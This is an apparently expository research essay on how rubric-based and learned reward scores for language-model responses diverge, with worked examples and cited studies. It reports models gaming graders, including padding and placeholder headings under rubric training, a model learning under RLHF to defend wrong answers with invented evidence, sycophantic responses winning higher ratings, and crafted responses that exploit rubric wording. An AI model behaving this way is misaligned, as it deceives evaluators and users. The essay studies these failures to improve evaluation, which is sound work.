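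In HUMAINE, a larger dataset, trade-offs appear to be a real but limited source of error when people supply their own ratings. The strict rule decided 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Among the decided comparisons where people had an overall choice, the rule contradicted that choice in 0.9%. The researchers then allowed trade-offs in which each of the four criteria had between 20% and 40% of the weight. This settled another 756 comparisons, but less reliably, with a disagreement rate of 3.9%.

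Inferring people's trade-offs from their choices did not remove the difficulty. For 80 people in MultiPref, the researchers inferred acceptable weights from up to four of each person's earlier choices. These weights settled 110 more comparisons but were wrong in 16 (15%) of the 106 where the person had a clear preference. Some people may apply different weights to different questions, which a fixed set of weights can't represent.

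### Lawyers' scores and lawyers' comparisons

The studies so far mostly rely on model verdicts or on ratings collected for another purpose. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practising lawyers use both methods. The 30 tasks, such as revising a contract clause or analysing a court order, came from a collection made by the legal AI company Harvey, and lawyers had written a rubric for each one. Each participant scored three outputs per task with the rubric on some tasks, and compared the three outputs in pairs without it on others.

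Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the outputs. To get "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions, the researchers prompted it for different degrees of six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. They then checked how well each method recovered this intended order.

| Measure | Pairwise comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling each task's judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
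| Share of single judgments that favour the intended winner | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation for a task is 1 if the three quality levels come out in the intended order and −1 if they come out reversed. Random orders would average 0, so the rubric result is only slightly better than chance. The difference is much smaller for single judgments, about 13 percentage points, but pooling judgments magnifies it. Each task had about 17 comparisons per pair of levels. If 17 independent judgments each have a 66.9% chance of being right, their majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance.

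The lawyers applied the criteria themselves, so a language model's grading errors can't explain their rubric scores. A more likely explanation is that the criteria missed much of what separated the versions. When the researchers compared outputs of different quality on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Removing penalties from the rubric scores made little difference. Yang and colleagues also suggest that comparing two documents is easier than scoring one on its own, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

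However, the intended order is a weak standard of quality. In 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, the version meant to be better was also longer. Counting words would have recovered the order far better than the lawyers did. To test how much length mattered, the researchers kept the excellent outputs and replaced the weaker ones with new versions that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had chosen the excellent output in 70.3% of the original pairs, but in only 43.7% of the altered ones.

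If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. Some of this effect may be legitimate, since longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions and counterarguments. Rewriting the weaker outputs may also have improved them in other ways. Still, the 0.908 partly reflects a preference for longer documents.

The prompts also raised or lowered all six qualities together, so the outputs rarely posed a choice like the one between E and F, where each response is better at something different. An additional test with mixed qualities gave similar results, but only with language models as graders. The study used 30 tasks from US commercial law, and one model wrote every output. It is good evidence that expert-written rubrics can miss differences that experts notice, but it provides little evidence about how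 often this happens elsewhere or whether the lawyers' preferences were sound.

### New criteria and repaired rubrics

One way to deal with omissions is to update the rubric as the responses change. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, which does this during training. For each prompt, the method pairs eight responses from the current model with eight from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the original rubric.

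A rubric can miss differences between responses that its writer might not think of before seeing them. For example, a rubric for a chemistry question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. A response that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets full marks, and so does one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Grading can also go wrong when a model learns to write that its own advice is the most relevant and the judge believes it.

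Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to look for missing criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of the criteria in the rubric and others that it omits. Under this assumption, the training update the rubric produces can differ from the one true quality would produce by at most an amount proportional to the total weight of the omitted criteria. Adding omitted criteria with the right weights lowers that limit, but adding criteria that people don't care about doesn't.

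In the experiments, the updated rubrics improved results by up to 8% over fixed ones. The tests included human-written rubrics that stayed the same throughout, so the gain did not come simply from grading the model on the newly added criteria. But a language model chose those criteria, and language models judged the open-ended comparisons. A developer could apply the same idea to E and F by comparing them with A through D and asking people whether the new differences matter. All the scores would then need recalculating with the expanded rubric, because a score of 0.65 on three criteria isn't comparable with 0.65 on eleven.

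In their PReMISE framework, Roy and colleagues treat a rubric as a measuring instrument. They audit general rubrics, meant for many prompts, by checking whether the criteria are well formed, whether scores are consistent, whether the rubric helps a judge predict preferences, and how easily a bad response can get a high score. To test the last of these, they have a language model write responses that try to satisfy a criterion's wording while violating its purpose. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the response at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which can't see that score, confirms the violation.

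No method of producing rubrics did best on all four points. Agreement between judges was a poor predictor of how easily they could be fooled. Judges agreed least when using rubrics from Auto-Rubric, but these rubrics also had the lowest rate of successful attacks, at 30%. Judges agreed much more when using rubrics from Inverse CAI, yet 52% of attacks succeeded.

Roy and colleagues tested two ways to improve the rubrics that PReMISE had derived from preference data. The first was to drop criteria that distinguish between responses but don't favour the preferred one often enough. This raised judges' accuracy on held-out comparisons from 65.0% to 68.6%. The second was to rewrite criteria that attacks had exploited, for example by stating what should not earn credit. This reduced the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges.

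Both gains are modest, and more than a third of attacks still worked. Language models carried out and confirmed the attacks, and human annotators agreed with about 73% of a sample of the confirmed ones. With the smallest judge tested, the rubrics repaired to fit preferences did worse than no rubric. Selecting criteria by how well they match existing preferences also makes the rubric less independent of a score learned from those preferences. If people want something different from new responses, both could be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would be misleading.

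### Where rubrics still help

The same studies also contain evidence for rubrics. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model improved from 0.214 to 0.316 on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used in its training. With the weaker judge, it peaked at 0.293 and then declined. HealthBench may omit some of the same things as the training rubrics, but the gain shows that the model learned to include medical content that physicians had asked for.

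Training on weighted sums also helped with writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness on a set of general criteria rose by 16 points for writing but fell for medicine, science and dialogue. Two judges from different model families, working without a rubric, preferred the trained model's writing in almost every decided pair. The researchers don't know why writing was different, but they suggest that the writing model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

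How strongly a developer optimises for the rubric score may also matter. The same researchers trained a model to imitate about 26,000 existing responses, each the highest-scoring of six candidates on the rubric. This model's appropriateness score on the medical criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3, whereas the score of the model trained to maximise the weighted sum fell to 26.0. Some of the gain may come from the quality of the candidates, and the imitating model did worse on two tests with answer keys. Still, choosing the best of six ordinary responses gives a model far less chance to exploit a rubric than hundreds of rounds of training on the score.

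Rubrics also show why one response scored higher, which a single preference can't. Yang and colleagues make this point despite the lawyers' results, and suggest that people use a rubric to guide a comparison instead of adding up its points. A lawyer could note which output cites the right authority and which handles exceptions better, then decide which is more useful to the client. For E and F, people could record their verdicts on evidence and fairness alongside their overall choice. If they agreed with the judge's verdicts but still chose F, misgrading of those criteria could not explain the result, so the developer would know to check the weights or look for something the rubric left out.

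## Preference inversion and proxy miscalibration defined and compared

When a rubric and a learned score favour different new responses, people may have come to dislike what the rubric rewards, or the learned score may not accurately measure what they prefer. Both explanations are claims about people's choices, and they need exact definitions because some findings that seem to support one of them do not.

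### Preference inversion

For pairs of original responses with different rubric scores, let q be the probability that a person chooses the higher-scored response, and let q′ be the same probability for pairs of new responses. A preference inversion occurs when q is above one half and q′ is below one half. A fall from 70% to 40% is therefore an inversion, while a fall from 70% to 55% means that the rubric predicts preferences less well but people still choose the higher-scored response more often than not. This definition does not use the learned score.

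One pair of responses can't establish an inversion. Rubric scores in the CoVal follow-up matched only a little over 60% of individual choices, so people often disagreed with the rubric even where it worked. If most people prefer F to E, that may be another such disagreement.

The developer also has to choose the pairs without looking at the learned score. Suppose people's choices match the learned score in all of 100 new pairs, and the rubric disagrees with it in 30. Across all 100 pairs, people chose the response with the higher rubric score 70% of the time, so there is no inversion. But a developer who examined only the 30 disagreements would find that people chose the response with the lower rubric score every time. People's choices probably matched the learned score in most disagreements among the original responses too, because the developer fitted the score to those choices.

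An inversion can occur without anyone's taste changing. Suppose people prefer the response with the higher rubric score 70% of the time when the two responses are of similar length, but only 40% of the time when the higher-scored one is much longer. If pairs with a much longer higher-scored response make up 20% of the original data, the overall rate is 64%. If they make up 90% of the new data, it is 43%. Preferences have inverted overall, but the rubric predicts them as well as before within each kind of pair, and adding a criterion about length might be enough to fix it.

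### Proxy miscalibration

Proxy miscalibration means that the learned score predicts the wrong preference rates for new responses. The predictions can be wrong in strength or in direction. In the earlier example, P is a 200-word response with a rubric score of 1, and Q is a 600-word response with a rubric score of 0.75. If the learned score predicts that 98% of people prefer Q but only 60% do, it has made a scale error, because the order is right but the strength is wrong. If only 40% prefer Q, it has made an order error.

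Whether a scale error matters depends on what the developer wants to know. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this the "ambiguity tolerance" of an application, meaning that a wrong reward function does no harm if it leads to the same result as the true one. A scale error doesn't change which response in a pair scores higher, but it does change the predicted share of people who prefer Q. So if most people prefer P and the learned score favours Q, the score must contain an order error.

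Errors in the size of gaps matter more when comparing whole models, because these comparisons average gaps over many prompts. Suppose a newer model truly leads by 1 on each of two prompts and trails by 1.5 on a third, for an average lead of 0.17. If the learned score puts the last gap at 3, the newer model appears to trail by 0.33 on average, even though the score picks the right winner on every prompt.

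### Two tempting arguments

A developer who trusts the learned score might reason as follows:

1. People's rankings determined the learned score.
2. The learned score predicts their choices among the original responses.
3. A score that predicts choices among the original responses also predicts them among new ones.
4. The learned score puts Q above P, while the rubric puts P above Q.

The conclusion is that people prefer Q, contrary to the rubric.

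Rankings determined the score, but they can reflect habits as well as considered preferences. For example, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

Predictions on the original responses may also be good because the pairs are easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach a model about format or refusals but little about subtle truthfulness.

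The step from original to new responses is the weakest. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested it using responses already rated for truthfulness and instruction following. They simulated a person who gave truthfulness one quarter of the weight and instruction following three quarters, then trained reward models on the simulated choices without including the ratings in the training data. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data, then tested each reward model on unseen response pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

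| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by less than 2 points on familiar pairs and by nearly 7 points on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who checked only familiar pairs would hardly have noticed the loss. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. Some accuracy was lost even with no correlation in training, so the correlation doesn't explain the whole gap. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) likewise found that a learned reward can appear close to the true one on its training data but lead to bad behaviour when a system is trained to maximise it.

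Even the disagreement between the two scores is uncertain. The judge may have credited P with meeting a criterion it fails, in which case correct grading might put Q ahead and the two scores would agree. The learned score's ranking of Q above P may also depend on an arbitrary choice, as it did when changing the unit of length reversed the prediction.

A developer who trusts the rubric might argue in the other direction, that the learned score must be broken.

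| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The rubric states what people want | It states what its authors thought to list, with weights that somebody chose |
| The judge applied the rubric correctly | A judge can become less accurate as the responses change |
| People preferred higher rubric scores among the original responses, so they still do | New responses can meet the same criteria in ways that people dislike |
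| The learned score disagrees with the rubric | It may have detected a quality that the rubric omits |

This argument is attractive because the criteria are explicit, but explicit criteria can still matter little to the people reading the response. The argument also assumes the rubric is correct, so a learned score could never count as evidence that the rubric was wrong, however well it predicted people's choices.

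Both arguments assume transport, meaning that a score's relation to preference carries over to new responses. One argument assumes this of the learned score, and the other assumes it of the rubric score. When the two scores disagree about most new pairs, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

### Why the scores alone cannot decide

The two scores and the original rankings cannot settle the matter in general. We can prove this by describing two possible worlds in which the developer has the same information but people's judgments of P and Q differ from one world to the other.

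Each step up the list of original responses added 0.25 to the rubric score and 100 words to the length. In the "length world", people care only about length, and every extra 100 words raises a response's value to them by 1. In the "criteria world", they care only about the rubric score, and every extra 0.25 raises the value by 1. One step up the list is therefore worth 1 in both worlds, and people choose the higher of two neighboring responses 73% of the time. Any given set of rankings is equally probable in the two worlds, so suppose that people produce the same set in both.

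The judge reads the same texts with the same rubric, so the rubric scores match. The fitting program receives the same features and rankings, so it returns the same learned score. In this example, that score is the smallest-weight head, with response length measured in hundreds of words.

| | Length world | Criteria world |
|---|---|---|
| Choices one step apart, original responses | 73% for the higher | 73% for the higher |
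| Rubric scores of P and Q | 1 and 0.75 | 1 and 0.75 |
| Learned score | Q by 3.7 | Q by 3.7 |
| What people choose | Q, 98% | P, 73% |
| Explanation of the disagreement | Preference inversion | Order error |

Any deterministic rule that uses only the scores and the original rankings gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. A randomized rule that picks Q with probability c is right with probability c in the length world and 1 − c in the criteria world, and these can't both exceed one half.

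The perfect correlation simplifies the example but isn't essential. Even if length and rubric score had varied independently in the original responses, none of those responses was as long as Q, so people in two worlds could still disagree about a response of that length. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a formal parallel for systems that infer a reward function from behaviour. For some kinds of training data, every true reward function has an alternative that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment but can take any value wherever the new environment works differently.

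Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions under which a developer could predict the choice between two unseen responses from people's average choice between original responses with the same features. First, the features must capture everything about a response that affects preference. Second, every combination of features must have some chance of appearing among the original responses. Third, no hidden trait of the people may influence both which responses they see and which they prefer. P's combination of rubric score and length fails the second condition.

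The proof doesn't show that the two worlds are equally likely. A developer might know from experience that people asking a quick question rarely want 600 words, which would make the criteria world more likely, but that evidence comes from outside the scores.

### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have had a similar problem with surrogate end points, measures that stand in for outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

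The drugs reduced extra heartbeats as intended, but more patients died. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs must have affected survival in some way that a count of extra beats doesn't capture.

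Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate is good for the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can occur even when a surrogate satisfies several formal standards statisticians had proposed. VanderWeele (2013) explains in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule out the paradox either.

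In the present problem, the surrogate is either score, the outcome is how much people like a response, and the treatment is the switch from an older model to a newer one. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Translated into these terms, they are:

- With either model, people tend to like a response more when its score is higher.
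- The newer model's responses are at least as likely as the older model's to exceed any given score.
- Among responses with the same score, people like the newer model's at least as much.

The last condition is the main concern. Suppose people rate the older model's responses 5 out of 10 on average, and their average rubric score is 0.5. For both models, an extra 0.1 of rubric score goes with an extra 0.6 of rating. The newer model's average rubric score is 0.7, so we would expect an average rating of 6.2. But it pads its responses, and people rate them 2 points lower than the older model's responses with the same rubric score. Its average rating is therefore 4.2, which is lower than the older model's despite the higher rubric score.

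In this example, people comparing two responses from the newer model still tend to prefer the one with the higher rubric score, so their preferences haven't inverted. The rubric fails to predict their preference only when they compare a response from the newer model with one from the older model. A developer who wants to know which model people prefer therefore has to look at pairs with one response from each.

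Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply the paradox to language model evaluation, where a new writing style can cause it even if the prompts stay the same. They learned a mapping from a cheap judge's scores to a stronger judge's scores. The mapping held for three other systems, but it overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on average. The stronger judge was GPT-5, so the experiment shows that one model's scores can fail to predict another's. A model's scores could fail to predict human judgments in the same way.

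### Split, indifferent and different raters

The definitions so far don't account for differences between people. Suppose that among the original responses, everyone chose the one with the higher rubric score 70% of the time. Among new responses, 45% of people do so 90% of the time, and the other 55% do so 10% of the time. The overall rate is now 46%, which counts as an inversion. But the first group follows the rubric more closely than before, and a developer who rewrote the rubric to suit the average would make it worse for them.

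Divided opinion can also cause an order error without any change in the responses. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, but Y wins 45% of its comparisons with X and all of those with Z, while X wins 55% against each. A Bradley–Terry score fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair puts Y first because Y wins more often in total. Voting theorists call this way of counting the Borda rule, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite earlier work showing that reward models follow it when they average over unobserved differences between people.

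If people choose P and Q equally often because they have no preference, there is no inversion and no correct order for the learned score to reverse. A prediction of 98% for Q is then wrong only about the strength of preference. People with no preference may still give answers that look firm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes one annotator who rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100, and classes such ratings as "non-attitudes", given without any real preference. If people with no preference tend to pick the response shown first, and that is usually Q, the result could look like a mild inversion.

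An even split can also hide two opposing camps. In a related result, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, under its model, comparisons alone can't determine both how good a response is on average and how much its value varies. To fix this, the method collects labels on whether each response, taken by itself, clears two fixed thresholds.

A change of raters can also look like an inversion. Suppose members of the public ranked the original medical answers and doctors rank the new ones. If the share of choices favouring the answer with the higher rubric score falls from 65% to 45%, the cause may be the new answers or the change of raters. The definition therefore has to hold the rater population fixed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that differences between raters can be mixed up with differences between prompts from the start when people write their own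 prompts, since medical experts ask more specialised questions and may prefer more technical answers. They simulated a similar case with two groups, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group had judged only its own kind of prompt, reward models predicted its choices on the other kind with just under 55% accuracy, even though the models were given the identity of the group.

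### When both scores are wrong

If the two scores pick opposite winners from a pair and most people prefer one of the responses, exactly one score is right. With more responses, both can be wrong about which is best. The rubric might rank P first and the learned score might rank Q first, while people prefer a third response that is short and also admits what it doesn't know. The two scores can also make the same mistake, for instance if the judge and the people who ranked the original responses were both impressed by confident citations. The scores then agree, so the developer can't detect the mistake by comparing them.

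An inversion and order errors can occur in the same set of pairs. Suppose people choose the response with the lower rubric score in 60 of 100 new pairs, and the learned score favours the response with the lower rubric score in all 100. The inversion is real, but the learned score is still wrong in 40 pairs. Replacing the rubric with the learned score would then be a modest improvement at best.

### When people prefer a false or harmful answer

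In the heart trial, everyone agreed that death was the outcome that mattered. Human preference is more open to dispute as an outcome, because people can prefer a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) separates three things a developer might measure: whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and whether a learned score predicts that they will approve of it.

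In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and earned twice as much if they judged correctly. They approved 9.4 percentage points more answers from the trained model than from the original, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

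The learned score predicted people's approval correctly here, since training on it did raise their approval. A rubric with the single criterion "gives the correct answer" would have shown almost no progress. The two measures would have disagreed about the trained model, and people would have agreed with the learned score, but dropping the correctness criterion would still have been a mistake. The evaluators had good reason to want that criterion, since they earned more for spotting errors. With more time or an answer key, many of them would presumably have changed their verdicts.

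More information may not change people's minds about an answer that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either affirmed their actions or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its responses higher in quality and trusted it more. Each person talked to only one of the models, so nobody chose directly between two responses, but the ratings suggest that people would prefer the affirming one.

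Suppose a rubric for personal advice includes the criterion "says where the user may be at fault". Among original responses that all raised the point gently, people might prefer those that did it best. Among new responses, some of which simply take the user's side, they might prefer the ones that fail the criterion. That would be a genuine inversion, and a learned score that predicted it would be accurate. The developer should drop the criterion if the rubric is meant to predict which response people will choose. If the rubric is meant to identify advice that serves them well, the criterion can stay, but the developer should expect good advice to be somewhat less popular. The case of P and Q is easier. If both are accurate and people just find 600 words tedious or 200 words too thin, their preference is a good reason to change the rubric.

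## What can be checked without new human rankings

Collecting human rankings takes time and money, so a developer will usually start with the old rankings, the two scores and other language models. Several checks using these can show that a score is faulty or explain why it favours a response. None can establish which response people prefer, because they would all give the same results in the length world and the criteria world, where people make opposite choices between P and Q.

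### Held-back rankings

The most common check is to hold out the rankings for some prompts, fit the learned score to the rest, and measure its pairwise accuracy and calibration on the held-out prompts. Poor results are a good reason to ignore the score on new responses. Good results show that the score fits the original kinds of responses, but as the example of P and Q showed, they are little evidence that this fit will transport to new kinds.

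A harder version holds back one kind of response, for instance by fitting the score to responses of up to 300 words and testing it on those of 400. This tests whether the score still works on a different kind of response, but only among kinds that people have already ranked. *SCOPE* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. Its method accepts a language-model judge's decision on a pair only when the judge's confidence passes a threshold, which is set to keep the error rate below 10%. The threshold worked on new pairs from the same benchmark and on a benchmark of similar difficulty. When it was set on an easy benchmark and applied to a harder one, the error rate reached 20%.

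### Refitting the score

A developer can refit the score on the same rankings after changing something that should make no difference, such as the random starting values, the unit of length, the penalty on large weights or the language model that supplies the internal features. The developer then compares the fits that predict held-back rankings about equally well. If some score P higher and others score Q higher, the rankings don't determine which is better, and the original verdict came from an arbitrary choice.

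Agreement between fits is harder to interpret, and changing only the random seed is a weak test. Suppose the developer measures length in hundreds of words and starts both weights at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. Every fit then favours Q, by between 3.6 and 3.9, because gradient descent ends near the smallest-weight solution each time. Even if twenty such fits agreed, recording length in thousands of words would reverse the result.

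Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found something similar with real reward models. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same copy agreed more often, so retraining only the reward models would have understated the uncertainty. Some errors also persisted across every retraining. In one case, all the reward models in a group gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user.

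Even heads that share frozen features can score the same response differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) fitted ten heads to about 50,000 preference pairs. The heads' scores for a single response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Each head's arbitrary zero point can't explain this, because the gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across heads. But the researchers trained the ten heads together for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may reflect unfinished training.

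Changing the underlying language model is a stronger test. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) fitted reward models to the same preference data with the same settings, using either Llama or Gemma as the base. They scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and independence relatively high, while the Gemma versions did so for words about love and relationships. With 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. One-word answers differ greatly from ordinary responses, but the result shows that the choice of base model can affect which values a learned score rewards.

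If around 17 people ranked four responses to each of 986 prompts, CoVal's original rankings would yield about 100,000 comparisons. These cover fewer than 6,000 distinct pairs of responses, though, so they probably constrain a head much less than 100,000 different pairs would. A developer who fits a head to them should try at least two base models before relying on the head's scores for GPT-5's responses.

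### Editing one feature at a time

Controlled edits show what a learned score rewards. To test length, a developer could add 400 words to P that repeat its points without changing any criterion verdict, then score both versions. With the smallest-weight head, which adds 0.94 for each extra hundred words, the score rises by about 3.8. That is slightly more than Q's lead of 3.7, so Q leads because it is longer. The test can't show whether this is a mistake, since people in the length world do prefer the longer response.

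An edit to real text seldom changes only one feature. Lengthening a response by repetition also makes it more tedious, and adding an example may make it clearer. Lengthening the response in several ways and checking whether the score rises each time is therefore safer than relying on one kind of edit. If repetition raises the score as much as useful detail does, the score probably depends on length itself.

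A developer can find some errors without new human rankings by making edits whose effect on people's preferences is already known. For example, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should not change which response people prefer. If a model ranks the same responses differently after the rewording, at least one ranking must be wrong, though consistent rankings can be wrong too. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, measures how consistently a model ranks four responses when the prompt's wording varies. One learned score had a pairwise accuracy of 70.0% and a consistency of 58.0%. A much larger language model that wrote out the whole ranking was almost as accurate, at 69.8%, but its consistency was only 16.3%.

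*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, adds a warning to the better response or a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one, and counts how often the ranking reverses. A reversal caused by the added praise shows that claiming quality can raise the score without improving the response. It doesn't show how much such claims affect which of P and Q scores higher, unless one of them contains a similar claim.

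### Describing a learned score in words

Edits can test only features that the developer thinks of. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe an OpenAI method called ARGO that looks for the features automatically. It searches for a written rubric that leads a judge to make the same choices as a reward model:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics.
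2. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses.
3. Each rubric earns a reward according to how closely the judge's preference probabilities match the reward model's.
4. Reinforcement learning makes successful rubrics more likely, and feedback on earlier attempts goes into the next round's instructions.

The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. ARGO's rubric for the first model gave high priority to concrete results, described as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and listed a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise. The rubric for the experts' model put more weight on accuracy, exact instructions and brevity. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't come only from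 differences between the people. In a separate test on web pages, a reward model gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons didn't work.

Rubrics trained on the first reward model's choices reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 64% for rubrics trained on the original human choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe. But in the main results they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If the same definition applies here, the first set of rubrics was trained and tested on the same model's choices, so the 12-point difference doesn't show that those rubrics were closer to what people want. Even they would then disagree with the reward model on about a quarter of the pairs, perhaps because some of what it rewards is hard to put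 into words.

ARGO needs no human labels once the reward model exists, so a developer could also run it on new responses. If the resulting rubric consistently rewarded long, confident guides, that would help explain a disagreement with the original rubric. The developer would still need to find out whether people like those guides.

### Regrading with a stronger judge

The rubric score also needs checking, which a stronger judge can do by regrading P and Q on the same criteria. If it finds that P fails a criterion the first judge credited, the rubric and preference scores may no longer disagree. If it confirms every verdict, misgrading becomes a less likely explanation for the disagreement.

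Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a stronger judge to monitor training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different family, graded the same responses to prompts from separate medical and science benchmarks. The researchers tracked four measures:

- the stronger judge's score
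- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected
- the full rubric score on the training prompts

For the largest model's medical answers, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

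Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce this pattern. If each judge's score equals true quality plus a constant, then

gap between judges = (quality + c₁) − (quality + c₂) = c₁ − c₂

The gap stays the same however much quality changes, so a widening gap means that at least one judge's bias has changed, but it doesn't show which judge's. The stronger judge might have become too harsh as the responses moved towards a style it marks down, and the researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule this out. They have other evidence against the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. For the two larger models at step 600, criteria that only the stronger judge credited made up at most 3.1% of the total, while those that only GPT-4o-mini credited made up at least 34.7%, so GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient judge in nearly all the disagreements. Late responses also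 consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

The paper is named for its remedy, which leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always earn credit. The table gives average percentages for the largest model late in training, with the gap in percentage points.

| Measure | Medical, all criteria | Medical, about half left out | Science, all criteria | Science, about half left out |
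|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Credited only by the training judge | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Full rubric score in training | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

The rubric score on the training prompts was nearly the same with and without dropout, so checking that score alone would not have revealed a problem. Nearly all the results come from one training run per setting, which makes the smaller differences uncertain. Because both judges applied the same criteria, comparing them could reveal misgrading but not a missing criterion.

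The stronger judge is also a model, and a developer can't assume that its known error rate applies to new responses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the text it is given. Suppose an older and a newer model each meet 60% of their criteria. The judge credits every criterion they meet, but it also credits 10% of those the older model fails and 30% of those the newer model fails. It scores the older model 64% and the newer one 72%. A developer who knows only the 10% figure and corrects both scores with it gets 60% and 69%, which slightly increases the newer model's false lead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise finds that reusing one set of error rates distorts comparisons between models more than estimates for a single model. Landesberg and Narayan saw a similar failure when their mapping between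 two judges overrated an unhelpful system.

### Reweighting old rankings

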